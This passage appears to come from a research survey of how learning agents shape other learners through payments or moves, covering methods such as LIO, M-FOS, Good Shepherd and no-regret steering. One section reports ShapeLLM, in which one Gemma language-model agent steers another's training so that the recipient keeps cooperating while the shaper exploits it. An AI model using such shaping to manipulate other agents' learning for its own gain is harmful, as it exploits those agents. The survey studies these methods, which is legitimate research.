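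Timing is probably also part of the cause. Suppose the preferred arm has an average reward of 0.59 and the learner's favourite 0.83, as in one of the paper's examples. Early on, the incentivizer adds 0.5 to the preferred arm's reward and subtracts 0.5 from the favourite's. It stops once the learner has tried the preferred arm ten times and the favourite twice, when the learner's estimates are 1.09 and 0.33. From then on, each random visit to the favourite gives about 0.83 and raises its average, while the preferred arm's average sinks towards 0.59. Leaving the other arms aside, a learner with $\epsilon = 0.4$ visits its favourite at random about once every 25 steps and switches to it after about 100 steps. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it visits only about once every 100 steps and doesn't switch before the episode ends. An incentivizer that had learned to intervene mainly at the start would therefore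 do well with the $\epsilon = 0.1$ learner and badly with the other.

### How far the test goes

The 15 learners in each training set shared one algorithm and one exploration setting and differed only in their rewards, so the incentivizer never practised on a variety of learning rules. The experiments don't include the obvious remedy, which is to train on a mixture of algorithms. They also don't show whether an episode of adaptation would have made the failed transfers succeed. Banerjee and colleagues point out that meta-learning guarantees adaptability only to learners from the same distribution as the training set.

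With MERMAIDE, the incentivizer therefore doesn't need the recipient's update rule, but it does need simulated learners that resemble the recipient. These might be easy to provide for a new piece of software. But Banerjee and colleagues also had taxes and subsidies in mind, where the recipients are people, and a simulator that learns as people do is much harder to build.

The recipients were also very simple learners, with no states to tell apart, whereas a recipient in Cleanup has to learn to behave differently at the river and among the apples. Each incentivizer dealt with one recipient at a time, so no recipient's behaviour affected what another learned.

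Finally, the learners didn't consider how their choices affected future interventions. This matters more for an incentivizer that identifies its recipients by their behaviour, because a recipient can gain by behaving like someone else. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) analyses this possibility for a regulator that estimates what kind of person it is dealing with and sets incentives accordingly.

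### Differentiating through fitted models of peers

MERMAIDE uses its predictions only as an input. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) instead differentiates through a learned model of the other agents. Its method concerns reputation, not payments, and it doesn't model learning, because the other agents in the main experiments follow fixed policies. But it shows how well a gradient can work when it runs through a model fitted entirely to public behaviour.

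In their game, agents meet in pairs. One agent, the donor, sees the other's reputation and decides how much to give, from 0 to 1. Giving lowers the donor's payoff by less than it raises the recipient's. The recipient then rates the donor, which updates the donor's reputation. An agent's generosity can thus benefit it much later, when one agent's rating influences another agent's gift.

The learning agent fits two small neural networks to each peer, one for how the peer gives and one for how it rates, using only actions and ratings that anyone can observe. It then freezes these models, replays the recorded meetings with the models in place of the real peers, and differentiates its own total reward through the chain of gifts and ratings. LIO differentiates through a change in the recipient's parameters, whereas here the peers' parameters never change and the gradient passes through their responses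 to a changed reputation.

In the main test, the agent had to learn both whom to help and how to rate others. One peer was more generous when its own reputation and its partner's were good, and the other never gave anything. Averaged over 20 runs, the agent earned 99% of the reference payoff for full cooperation, as much as when it could differentiate through the peers' real policies. Three standard reinforcement-learning methods earned 69% to 80% and learned to treat everybody the same.

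The fitted models were less dependable under Stern Judging, a stricter rule that gives an agent a bad rating for refusing to help someone with a good reputation or for helping someone with a bad one. When the agent updated its models during training, it learned to treat peers differently according to their reputation in only one of three runs. Its behaviour had become too uniform to show how peers would respond to anything else. Lin and colleagues then let the agent act at random for 100 episodes, fitted the models to those data and kept them fixed. With more exploration and longer training as well, seven of ten runs succeeded, and in those seven the agent earned 94% of what it earned with direct access.

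Even then, the simulated payoff stayed about 1.0 above the real one throughout training, although the models' predictions were never off by more than 0.012 on an evenly spaced set of test cases. Lin and colleagues suggest that small errors built up over the roughly 50 meetings in an episode. An incentivizer that simulates many of a recipient's updates could have the same problem, since a model that is accurate at each step can still give the wrong total.

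Some results also depended on meeting the same partner repeatedly. When each donor met each recipient only once per episode, the agent's payoff in the main test fell to 80% of the reference, and it gave everyone the same rating. For an agent that learns only how to rate others, the paper reports 66% of the reference in one place and 96% in another.

### Modelling the learning itself

To use LIO's gradient with an unfamiliar recipient, an incentivizer would need a differentiable model of how the recipient's policy changes after a reward. MERMAIDE's world model comes fairly close, because its predictions depend on past interventions. But accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate derivatives. The world model was trained on interventions of only three sizes, so its training data contain no direct evidence about the effect of a slightly larger one. No published incentive method seems to learn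 such a model for an unknown update rule and differentiate through it.

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that when an incentivizer and its recipients are all learning, the usual guarantees of an efficient outcome fail unless the incentivizer can infer how the recipients learn and design its payments accordingly.

*DIML* (2026) tries to recover an unknown payment rule from the actions of agents that are learning under it. Like LIO, it differentiates through the agents' learning, but it assumes their learning rule. Under this rule, each agent keeps a score for every action and moves each score towards the payoff that action would have brought, even if the agent didn't take it. The bandit learners in MERMAIDE update only the arm they chose, so the assumed rule, though plausible, would describe them badly.

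*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes less. It estimates a learner's rewards from its behaviour, assuming the learner either does about as well in the long run as the best fixed strategy or settles into choosing better actions more often. Many algorithms meet one of these conditions, so the incentivizer wouldn't have to know which algorithm the recipient uses. But the conditions describe long-run behaviour and don't determine the recipient's next update, which LIO's gradient needs more than it needs the recipient's rewards.

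## Can incentives be learned without any model of how the recipient learns?

LIO needs a formula for the recipient's next update. An incentivizer can do without one by keeping its payment rule fixed while the recipient learns for many episodes, then judging the rule by the outcome. It can also ignore the individual updates and assume where they lead, for example to an equilibrium.

### Scoring a whole learning run

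Yang and colleagues tried a simple version of this as a baseline in the asymmetric Escape Room. A1 has a give-reward action and keeps the same policy for an "epoch" of many episodes while A2 learns. At the end of the epoch, the two agents play some test episodes, and A1 learns only from its average extrinsic reward in them.

This baseline improved more slowly than LIO, even though Yang and colleagues chose a fast-learning recipient to keep its epochs short. That recipient was a tabular Q-learner, which stores one value for each action in each state and has no network to train. LIO's recipient was a policy-gradient learner, so the two methods were tested with different recipients. The baseline also works only when one agent gives incentives and the other receives them, because if both agents did both, each would have to learn more slowly than the other.

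*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into two nested loops. In the inner loop, "participants" learn by gradient ascent while a "mechanism" keeps its policy fixed. In the outer loop, the mechanism adjusts its policy to increase its total return over the whole inner loop. Each run starts with new participants whose parameters are random. Because the total covers every stage of learning, the mechanism avoids short-horizon bias as long as the run is long enough for slow effects to appear.

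Balaguer and colleagues estimated the outer update in two ways, and only one of them does without a model of the learner. The other differentiates through the entire inner loop, so it needs the participants' parameters and learning rule, like LIO. The model-free version uses *evolution strategies*. It runs $N$ copies of the inner loop, shifts the mechanism's parameters by random noise $\epsilon_i$ in copy $i$, and records the total return $R_i$. With noise of standard deviation 1, as in the experiments, it then moves the parameters in the direction

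$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon_i R_i .$$

Shifts that led to higher returns get more weight, and nothing in the formula refers to how the participants learn.

The tests of both versions used 12 repeated two-player games, in which the mechanism was one of the players and influenced the other through its moves. Both versions matched the best alternative strategy in 11 games and beat all the alternatives in the twelfth, the prisoner's dilemma. Knowing the learning rule therefore made little difference to the final result, but it greatly reduced the interaction needed for training. With evolution strategies, each outer update used 256 inner loops of 50 participant updates, or 12,800 participant updates. Training for 10,000 outer updates therefore took 128 million participant updates, even though each participant's policy consisted of just five probabilities.

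### A mechanism that worked with people

In another experiment, the mechanism influenced participants through money. Four participants each received an endowment and chose how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and the mechanism divided it among them. If it divided the fund equally, a participant who put in 1 would get back only 0.4 from that contribution, and so would earn more by keeping the money. The mechanism was designed to maximise the participants' average earnings, which makes it more like MetaGrad's designer than a self-interested incentivizer.

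The trained mechanism produced higher earnings than four fixed rules, both with simulated participants and with people. One of those rules divided the fund in proportion to contributions. Under that rule everyone gets back 1.6 for each unit they contribute, so contributing everything is the best choice. With simulated participants, the trained mechanism's advantage over this rule must therefore come from making them learn faster. Under the proportional rule, participants with small endowments gain little by contributing a larger share, so their gradients are small and they learn slowly, and each run lasted only ten steps.

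The human test involved 236 groups of four, who played for real money. When people dropped out, random choices replaced theirs. Balaguer and colleagues excluded these random choices from the analysis, but they made up 39% of all responses, so many of the remaining people were playing with partners who chose at random.

Balaguer and colleagues trained this mechanism by differentiating through simulated gradient learners, so the human result isn't evidence that incentives can be learned without a model. It does suggest that an incentive rule trained on one kind of learner can work with another, since people presumably don't learn by gradient ascent. But this was an easy case for transfer, because almost anyone who wants more money will contribute more if contributing pays.

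### Shaping that changes during the run

The mechanism in Balaguer and colleagues' *The Good Shepherd* keeps one policy for the whole run. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, let the shaping agent change its policy as its opponent learns. Their method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's learning as a meta-game in which each step is a whole episode of the ordinary game. At each step, M-FOS chooses its policy for the next episode, and its reward is the return from that episode. The opponent updates between steps. M-FOS trains with standard methods, either PPO or a genetic algorithm, to maximise its total return over the run. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) describes the method in *The Good Shepherd* as a simplified M-FOS without memory.

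"Model-free" here means that M-FOS doesn't use the opponent's learning rule or rewards, though it can still use the opponent's policy. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) distinguishes a version that receives all the agents' policy parameters from one that receives only past trajectories. Lu and colleagues used the parameters in matrix games and the trajectories in the Coin game.

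"Model-Free Opponent Shaping" tested M-FOS in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the LIO experiments. The table shows average rewards per round when an ordinary gradient learner faced different partners for 100 updates.

| Partner | Partner's reward | Ordinary learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 |

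M-FOS did better than LOLA without any model of the learner's next update, although LOLA had an exact one. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because LOLA considers only one update ahead. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between defecting and rewarding cooperation just enough to keep the learner from giving up on cooperating. This made the learner's policy swing back and forth. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2 per round.

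The results also depend on how M-FOS is trained. Against LOLA, it averaged −0.73 with the genetic algorithm and −1.03 with PPO. Lu and colleagues report the better figure for each pairing in their main results. In the Coin game, where M-FOS saw only trajectories, it scored 44.26 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.62. Two PPO learners playing each other scored 4.25 each.

M-FOS agents can learn to cooperate with their opponents instead of exploiting them. Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS agents against ordinary learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents. Pairs trained this way mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma, almost the same score as full cooperation.

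### Crediting an action for later episodes

The recipient often learns from a batch of episodes that it plays in parallel, which makes it harder to assign credit to the actions that shape its learning. With a batch of size $B$, an action in one episode contributes only about $1/B$ of the recipient's next update, but the new policy then applies in all $B$ episodes.

Meulemans and colleagues derived a policy gradient that accounts for this. Their agent has one policy, with a memory that extends over all the episodes in a run, and its gradient is

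$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{b=1}^{B} \sum_{l} \nabla \log \pi(a_l^b \mid h_l^b) \cdot \frac{1}{B}\left(R_l^{b,\text{now}} + \sum_{b'=1}^{B} R_l^{b',\text{later}}\right)\right].$$

Here $a_l^b$ is the agent's action at step $l$ of game $b$, and $h_l^b$ is everything it has observed in that game so far. $R_l^{b,\text{now}}$ is its reward from that step to the end of the current episode, and $R_l^{b',\text{later}}$ is its reward in all later episodes of game $b'$. Meulemans and colleagues proved that this expression is the exact gradient of the agent's average total return.

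Suppose the batch contains ten games and an action lowers the agent's reward by 2 now. The action also changes the recipient's update, which raises the agent's later reward by 0.3 in each game, or 3 in total, so the action is worthwhile. An agent that credits an action only with later rewards from the same game would count a gain of 0.3 against a loss of 2, and would learn to avoid the action.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't assign this credit to a give-reward action. The theorem applies to any kind of action, so the agent's actions could include payments, although Meulemans and colleagues tested only ordinary moves. The agent doesn't need to know the recipient's learning rule, but the rule has to stay the same during training.

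The M-FOS update gives too much weight to the current episode. This affected the results when Meulemans and colleagues trained M-FOS and their own method on sampled games of prisoner's dilemma, using the same recurrent network. M-FOS defected from the start, while their agent first got ordinary learners to cooperate and then exploited them towards the end of the run, earning considerably more.

In a two-player version of Cleanup where agents can freeze each other with a beam, their method also earned more than M-FOS. Ordinary learners paired with it used the beam less and did more of the cleaning, but they were still better off than with agents trained by the other methods, because the river was cleaner and more apples grew. A shaper that gets the larger share can therefore still benefit its recipient if the total grows enough.

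The benefits were less dependable when every agent was a shaper. In the prisoner's dilemma, groups made up only of shapers kept defecting against each other, but mixed groups with some ordinary learners learned to cooperate. By training against ordinary learners, a shaper learns that its behaviour can change what others learn. Training against other shapers then discourages extortion, because they don't give in.

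### Recipients that are language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* introduced ShapeLLM, which adapts M-FOS to language models. The shaper had no access to the recipient's parameters or learning rule, but its prompt included a running count of past outcomes, such as how often both players had cooperated. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and chose each move by generating a single token. The recipient updated its weights with PPO after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after five episodes.

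The table compares average rewards per round after training. The payoffs differ from those in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with mutual defection now worth 1 to each player.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

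In the prisoner's dilemma, the recipient kept cooperating with a shaper that almost always defected. Changing the shaper's payoffs so that it preferred mutual cooperation raised the recipient's average to 2.86. The method can thus help or harm a recipient, depending on the shaper's payoffs. In Stag Hunt, where the two players' interests agree, both did much better than ordinary learners, which settled on the worse equilibrium in 90% of runs.

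An ordinary learner with a summary of past moves in its prompt didn't achieve these results, so the slower update matters too. Each shaping result comes from five training runs with one small model, in games with two possible moves. The paper suggests that larger models or negotiation in natural language could lead to different results.

No published experiment seems to use learned payments to shape a language model as it trains. Payments might be easier to study than moves, because a payment enters the recipient's reward directly.

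### Following the social gradient

All these shaping methods have to try many behaviours on learning recipients. If a planner knows that the recipients will settle into an equilibrium, it can instead adjust its incentives during a single run.

*Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) considers agents that each choose a number $x_i$, such as how much electricity to use. Each agent minimises its private cost plus an incentive $p_i x_i$, where $p_i$ is a charge if positive and a payment if negative. The planner wants to minimise a social cost $\Phi(x)$ that depends on the agents' choices but not on the incentives.

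Let $x^*(p)$ be the equilibrium that the agents reach under incentives $p$. By the chain rule, the effect of the incentives on the social cost is

$$\nabla_p \Phi(x^*(p)) = Dx^*(p)^{\top} \, \nabla\Phi(x^*(p)).$$

The matrix $Dx^*(p)$ measures how the equilibrium responds to incentives. It depends on the agents' private costs, so the planner usually doesn't know it. Vasileiou and colleagues leave it out and change the incentives according to

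$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \nabla\Phi(x^*(p)).$$

The planner raises the charge on an action if more of that action would increase the social cost, and lowers it if more would reduce the social cost. This works because a higher charge discourages the action. More exactly, under their assumptions $w^\top Dx^*(p)\, w$ is negative for every nonzero vector $w$, so

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \nabla\Phi^{\top} Dx^*(p)\, \nabla\Phi < 0$$

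until the planner reaches the social optimum, where $\nabla\Phi = 0$.

For example, if a single agent has the private cost $x^2$, its best choice is $x = -p/2$. The planner wants $x = 1$, so it uses the social cost $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2$. It starts with no incentive and takes steps of size 0.5. It first offers a payment of 0.5 per unit, and the agent chooses 0.25. It then offers 0.875, and the agent chooses about 0.44. The payment approaches 2 per unit and the agent's choice approaches 1. If the agent's cost were $2x^2$, the same rule would end at a payment of 4 per unit, so the planner doesn't need to know which cost function the agent has.

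The planner must keep providing the incentive, because the agent would return to $x = 0$ without it. In the first case, the planner gives the agent a reward of 2 for an action that lowers the agent's own payoff by 1. The method has no counterpart to LIO's cost term, so it cannot weigh the size of the incentive against the benefit.

#### When the agents are still learning

Real agents need time to reach an equilibrium. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore let both sides adjust together, with the planner moving more slowly:

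$$x_{k+1} = x_k + a_k\left(f(x_k, p_k) - x_k\right), \qquad p_{k+1} = p_k + \beta_k \nabla\Phi(x_k).$$

The function $f$ stands for the agents' learning rule, which the planner doesn't know. Both step sizes shrink over time, but $\beta_k$ shrinks faster, so that the agents can keep up with the incentives. For example, $a_k = k^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_k = 1/k$ would satisfy the paper's requirements.

Vasileiou and colleagues proved that the agents' actions converge to the social optimum and the incentives to the values that sustain it, if:

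- Each agent's marginal cost rises steeply enough with its own action, compared with the agents' effects on each other, that every set of incentives leads to exactly one equilibrium.
- The social cost is smooth and strongly convex, and its minimum isn't at the edge of the range of possible actions.
- With fixed incentives, the agents' learning would converge to the equilibrium from any starting point, within a time bound that holds for all allowed incentives.
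- The planner knows a safe set of incentives and skips any update that would leave it.

The last condition requires some of the private information that the method was supposed to avoid, because the safe set depends on the agents' costs. Vasileiou and colleagues call this "a necessary compromise" and suggest that a planner might have a cautious estimate. In their simulations, the method converged with three learning rules, in games with two and five agents.

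The prisoner's dilemma and the Escape Room fall outside the theorem. In the prisoner's dilemma, A2 loses 1 by cooperating no matter how often it cooperates, so its marginal cost is constant. The rule might still be useful there. If $\Phi$ is the squared gap between A2's cooperation and full cooperation, the planner keeps raising the payment until A2 cooperates, even though A2 doesn't respond at first. An exact gradient through A2's best response would be zero for payments below the threshold of 1.

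The rule gets past the threshold because the social-gradient method builds the planner's desired action into $\Phi$. An LIO agent has to learn from its own return that pulling the lever is useful.

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) instead estimates the agents' private costs from their responses. The planner alternates between random incentives, which reveal more about the costs, and incentives based on its current estimates. With the best setting its theorem covers, the total squared distance from the desired actions grows no faster than $t^{2/3}\log t$ over $t$ rounds, so the average distance shrinks to zero. The social-gradient theorem gives no such rate, but this method assumes that each agent immediately responds optimally, that agents don't affect each other's costs, and that those costs are polynomials.

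### Steering learners that have no regret

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, make the weaker assumption that agents are *no-regret learners*. An agent's *regret* is what the best fixed strategy would have earned minus what the agent earned, and a no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero. Many algorithms have this property, and the payer doesn't need to know which one an agent uses.

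A mediator wants the agents to play a particular Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own action alone. It can give payments but not fines. In a game where everyone moves once per round and rewards lie between 0 and 1, it uses this rule:

| | All the others play their part | Someone else doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays its part | $\alpha$ | $1 + \alpha$ |
| Agent does something else | 0 | 0 |

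The payment of 1 covers the most an agent could lose by playing its part when others don't. The small bonus $\alpha$ makes playing its part strictly better, whatever the others do. As more agents play their parts, the payment of 1 becomes rare.

Dividing the rewards in the earlier Stag Hunt by 3 puts them between 0 and 1. If A2 hunts hare, then without the payment A1 earns 1/3 by hunting hare and nothing by hunting stag. With the payment, A1 earns $1 + \alpha$ by hunting stag. Once both hunt stag, each earns 1 from the game and only $\alpha$ from the mediator.

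#### What the guarantee costs

Suppose there are $n$ agents, and each agent's regret after $T$ rounds is at most $R(T)$, measured relative to the largest total reward it could get in one round. Let

$$\varepsilon = \frac{4nR(T)}{T}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

Zhang and colleagues proved that once $T$ is large enough for $\alpha$ to be at most 1, the average payment to each agent per round is at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The same bound applies to the gap between the outcomes over the $T$ rounds and the target equilibrium. This gap is the sum of the absolute differences in how often each outcome occurs, so it is 0 for a perfect match and 2 if the target never occurs.

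For learners whose regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, both bounds shrink as $T^{-1/4}$. With two agents and $R(T) = \sqrt{T}$, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 10 million rounds. By then, the mediator could have paid each agent up to a million in total, in a game where an agent can earn at most 1 per round. The actual payments could be much lower, since Zhang and colleagues didn't try to find the best constants.

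The average payment can shrink to zero, but Zhang and colleagues proved that no fixed total budget is enough in general. In their counterexample, two learners can stay at a bad equilibrium whenever the mediator offers too little to disturb it, and collect the money when the mediator offers more. The budget runs out after a limited number of rounds with these larger offers, so the learners return to the bad equilibrium with very little regret.

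The payments needed also depend on what the mediator can observe. In games with several moves per round, a mediator that sees only the moves actually played doesn't know what agents would have done in other situations. Zhang and colleagues proved that in this case no fixed cap on the payment per round works for every game. Steering is possible if the cap can grow with $T$, but the bounds shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/8}$. Ignoring constants, making them ten times smaller takes 100 million times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times as many when the mediator can see complete strategies.

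#### Which outcomes and learners it covers

The target has to be an equilibrium of the original game, which rules out mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A no-regret learner will keep cooperating there only as long as the payments cover what it loses by cooperating. The same is true of pulling the lever in the Escape Room. This matches Baumann and colleagues' finding that cooperation continued after their planner was removed in Stag Hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

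The recipients in several other experiments didn't behave like no-regret learners, which can't earn less for long than a constant action would guarantee. M-FOS held its opponent to −2.14 when constant defection would have earned at least −2, and ShapeLLM's recipient earned 0.10 when constant defection would have earned at least 1. LIO's recipient in the asymmetric Escape Room averaged less than the 0 it would have earned by standing still. The no-regret property therefore protects learners from the worst exploitation as well as making them predictable.

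### Working from trajectories alone

*Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (2024) falls between these methods and the ones that calculate a full gradient. A leader adjusts the recipients' environment by stochastic gradient descent on the leader's objective. This requires sample trajectories from recipients that have approximately solved their learning problem, but no information about how they solved it. The recipients can use a wide range of algorithms, including soft Q-learning, which keeps their choices partly random. The paper also offers a faster algorithm for leaders that can control how the recipients train.

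It may seem surprising that samples from one set of incentives can tell the leader what would happen under slightly different ones. The lever example shows how this can work. Suppose again that A2 has finished learning and gets a bonus of weight $\tau$ for keeping its choices random. If it pulls the lever with probability $p$ at a payment of $\eta$, the derivative of that probability is

$$\frac{dp}{d\eta} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\tau}.$$

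A1 can estimate $p$ by counting how often A2 pulls the lever. If it also knows $\tau$, it can calculate the derivative without changing the payment or knowing how A2 learned. At a payment of 0.5 with $\tau = 0.5$, A2 pulls about 27% of the time, and that probability rises at a rate of about 0.39 per unit of payment. But this method replaces an assumption about A2's learning rule with one about its final behaviour. If A1 assumes a value of $\tau$ that is half the true one, its estimate of the derivative will be twice as large as it should be.

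### What each method needs

| Method | Influence through | What it must know or observe | Interaction | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' two-timescale baseline | Payments | Recipient's current move and A1's later return | One score per epoch | None |
| Balaguer and colleagues, evolution strategies | Moves | Mechanism's own return | 12,800 recipient updates per outer update | None |
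| Lu and colleagues' M-FOS | Moves | Recipient's policy, or past trajectories | 100 recipient updates per run in matrix games, over many runs | None |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Moves | Own observations and rewards in all parallel games | Many runs | Unbiased gradient |
| ShapeLLM | Moves | Past moves | Five recipient updates per shaper update | None |
| Vasileiou and colleagues' social gradient | Payments and charges | Social cost of each action, and a safe set of incentives | One continuing run | Convergence to the social optimum |
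| Zhang and colleagues' steering | Payments | The game, a target equilibrium and a bound on regret | One run, possibly millions of rounds | Average payment and distance from the target shrink to zero |
| *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* | Changes to the recipients' environment | Trajectories from nearly trained recipients | New samples for each leader update | Not compared here |

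The methods with convergence guarantees start from a description of the desired behaviour, so they suit a regulator or platform that knows what it wants people to do but not how they will learn. The shaping methods can discover useful behaviour from their own returns, but they need many recipients to practise on, or one that keeps learning throughout their experiments. An LIO agent that meets an unfamiliar learner has neither a specified target nor many recipients to practise on, and none of these methods gives it a guarantee.

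## Does the method hold up with more agents and with recipients who respond strategically?

Most experiments with LIO involved two or three agents, and the recipients learned from incentives exactly as the incentivizer assumed. In a larger group, each incentivizer has more recipients to influence, but also more peers who might provide the incentives instead. A recipient that plans ahead can refuse incentives or make its cooperation depend on them.

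### What grows with the group

LIO's gradient has one term for each recipient, so a single incentivizer's computation grows linearly with the number of agents. Yang and colleagues cite this linear growth and the five-agent Escape Room as evidence that the method scales. If all $N$ agents give incentives, there are $N(N-1)$ terms, or 20 with five agents and 90 with ten, which is still manageable.

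Noise is a bigger problem, because A1 judges each recipient's actions by A1's own return, which also depends on what everyone else did. In the two-agent Escape Room, A2's choice always decides whether A1 can leave. In the five-agent game, which needs three pullers, one agent's choice matters to an agent at the door only if exactly two of the remaining three pull the lever. That happens 22% of the time if they choose at random, and less than 3% of the time once each pulls with probability 0.1.

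*D3C* objects that each LIO agent needs every other agent's policy, incentive function and return, which makes the method hard to scale and decentralise. The objection is partly overstated, because A1 needs to know the incentives other agents give A2 only if A1 has to simulate A2's update.

The *D3C* paper also reports that ordinary actor-critic learners did well in LIO's restricted version of Cleanup, contrary to Yang and colleagues' results. If agents can solve that version without incentives, LIO's success there is weak evidence that it would work in harder versions.

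### Results in larger groups

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested LIO in Cleanup with three, five and ten agents, and in Harvest with ten. They used Yang and colleagues' code and ran each method five times. LIO learned to cooperate within two million steps in three-agent Cleanup, but was less effective in the larger groups.

Other parts of the game changed along with the number of agents. The three-agent game used the same 10 by 10 map size, apple growth rate and waste settings as Yang and colleagues' larger map. The five-agent map was 25 by 18, with episodes twice as long and a basic apple growth rate one-sixth as high. The ten-agent map was 48 by 18, too large for an agent to see all of it. LIO may therefore have struggled with distance and scarce rewards as well as with the size of the group.

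*MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) compared LIO with MATE, in which agents exchange rewards of a fixed size. The figures are averages over eight runs and show the share of collected coins that matched the collector's colour in the Coin game, and total reward in Harvest.

| Game | Ordinary learners | LIO | MATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game, two agents, smaller rewards | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
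| Coin game, six agents | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Harvest | 1220 | 1192 | 1177 |

Agents that ignore colour would score about 0.17 in the six-agent game, so LIO had almost no effect on average. The two Coin games also differ in reward size, but the two-agent game, where LIO did help, had the smaller rewards. In Harvest, both incentive methods ended slightly below ordinary learners.

The experiments with fixed rewards suggest one reason why larger groups are harder. As the number of agents grew, a narrower range of reward sizes produced cooperation. In the two-agent game, rewards of 1 or 2 worked well when both agents gave the same amount, but the agents cooperated less when one gave 1 and the other gave 2. LIO agents learn their reward sizes separately, and nothing in the method makes those sizes match.

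### Who should pay?

Dong and colleagues blame a *second-order social dilemma*, in which everyone benefits when someone rewards others for cooperating, but each agent would rather let someone else do the rewarding.

The lever example shows how this can affect LIO. When A1 alone received 10 from a pull, it calculated a gain of 0.244 per unit of incentive against a cost of 0.2, and raised its offer. If A1 and A3 instead each receive 5, and their offers add up to the same 0.5, each calculates a gain of only 0.122 against the same cost. Both therefore lower their offers, even though an extra unit from either would gain them 0.244 together, more than the 0.2 it would cost.

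A smaller cost coefficient helps, but even a small one can be near the limit of what works. At a step size of $10^{-4}$, splitting the benefit lowers the largest workable coefficient in this toy game from about 0.00013 to 0.00006. In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues used a coefficient of $10^{-4}$, which is between these two limits.

The five-agent Escape Room is a mild test of this problem because the two agents who leave by the door each receive the full 10, so a second winner doesn't reduce what the first gains by rewarding the others. In Cleanup, by contrast, extra harvesters compete for the same apples.

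#### A game with punishers

Dong and colleagues analysed the dilemma in a one-step game with ten agents. A contributor pays 1 to add 3 to a common fund, which all participants share equally. A defector takes its share without contributing, and an agent that stays out receives 1. Without punishment, learning cycles through these three strategies. Defectors displace contributors, then agents drop out because there is little left to share.

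A *punisher* contributes and also pays to fine defectors. If everyone participates, and $x_C$, $x_D$ and $x_P$ are the shares of contributors, defectors and punishers, the rewards are:

- Contributor: $3(x_C + x_P) - 1$
- Punisher: $3(x_C + x_P) - 1 - 0.35\,x_D$
- Defector: $3(x_C + x_P) - 2x_P$

| Population | Contributor | Punisher | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% punishers, 20% contributors, 20% defectors | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
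| 40% punishers, 40% contributors, 20% defectors | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.60 |

When 60% of agents are punishers, defecting is the worst choice, but punishing brings slightly less reward than contributing without punishing. If enough punishers stop punishing and only contribute, defecting becomes the best choice.

The policy gradient has the same bias. Let $V_i$ be agent $i$'s expected reward and let $\theta_{i,P}$, $\theta_{i,C}$ and $\theta_{i,D}$ be its probabilities of punishing, contributing and defecting. Then

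$$\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial \theta_{i,P}} - \frac{\partial V_i}{\partial \theta_{i,C}} = -\frac{0.35}{10} \sum_{j \neq i} \theta_{j,D} \le 0 .$$

Whenever others might defect, the gradient favours contributing over punishing. Dong and colleagues conclude that the population ends up not cooperating, whatever its starting point.

That conclusion seems too strong for exact gradients. The difference is zero when nobody defects, so a population with enough punishers could eliminate defection and then stop changing. Cooperation would break down only if something kept producing defectors. Random exploration, which LIO depends on, would do that.

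#### Adding the effect on learning

The formula also treats the other agents' policies as fixed, so it leaves out the effect LIO was designed to capture, which is that a fine today makes defectors less likely to defect after their next update. In an appendix, Dong and colleagues add this effect by differentiating through the other agents' updates. They use a version of the game without the option to stay out, in which an agent chooses separately whether to contribute and whether to punish.

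With the same payoffs, suppose every agent contributes half the time and punishes half the time. If the others learn with step size $\beta$, the derivative of an agent's reward with respect to its own probability of punishing is about

$$-0.16 + 0.63\,\beta .$$

The negative part is mainly the reward the agent immediately gives up by punishing. The positive part comes mostly from the agent's one-tenth share of what others contribute after learning. Punishing more is worthwhile only if $\beta$ is above about 0.25. Below that, an agent that differentiates through the others' learning still prefers to let someone else punish.

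The slow learner in the lever example caused the same difficulty. Dong and colleagues note that the sign depends on the learning rate and that a closed-form solution is hard to find when every agent learns its incentives this way.

### Pushing similar agents to pay alike

Their remedy is *homophily*, the tendency of similar individuals to associate. Agents that act alike towards the environment learn to give incentives alike. In the punisher game, contributors and punishers both contribute, so whichever of the two is less common tends to convert to the other. This adds a term to the gradient difference:

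$$2\lambda \,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{j \neq i} (\theta_{j,P} - \theta_{j,C})\Big) \min(\theta_{i,C}, \theta_{i,P}), \qquad \lambda = 0.2 .$$

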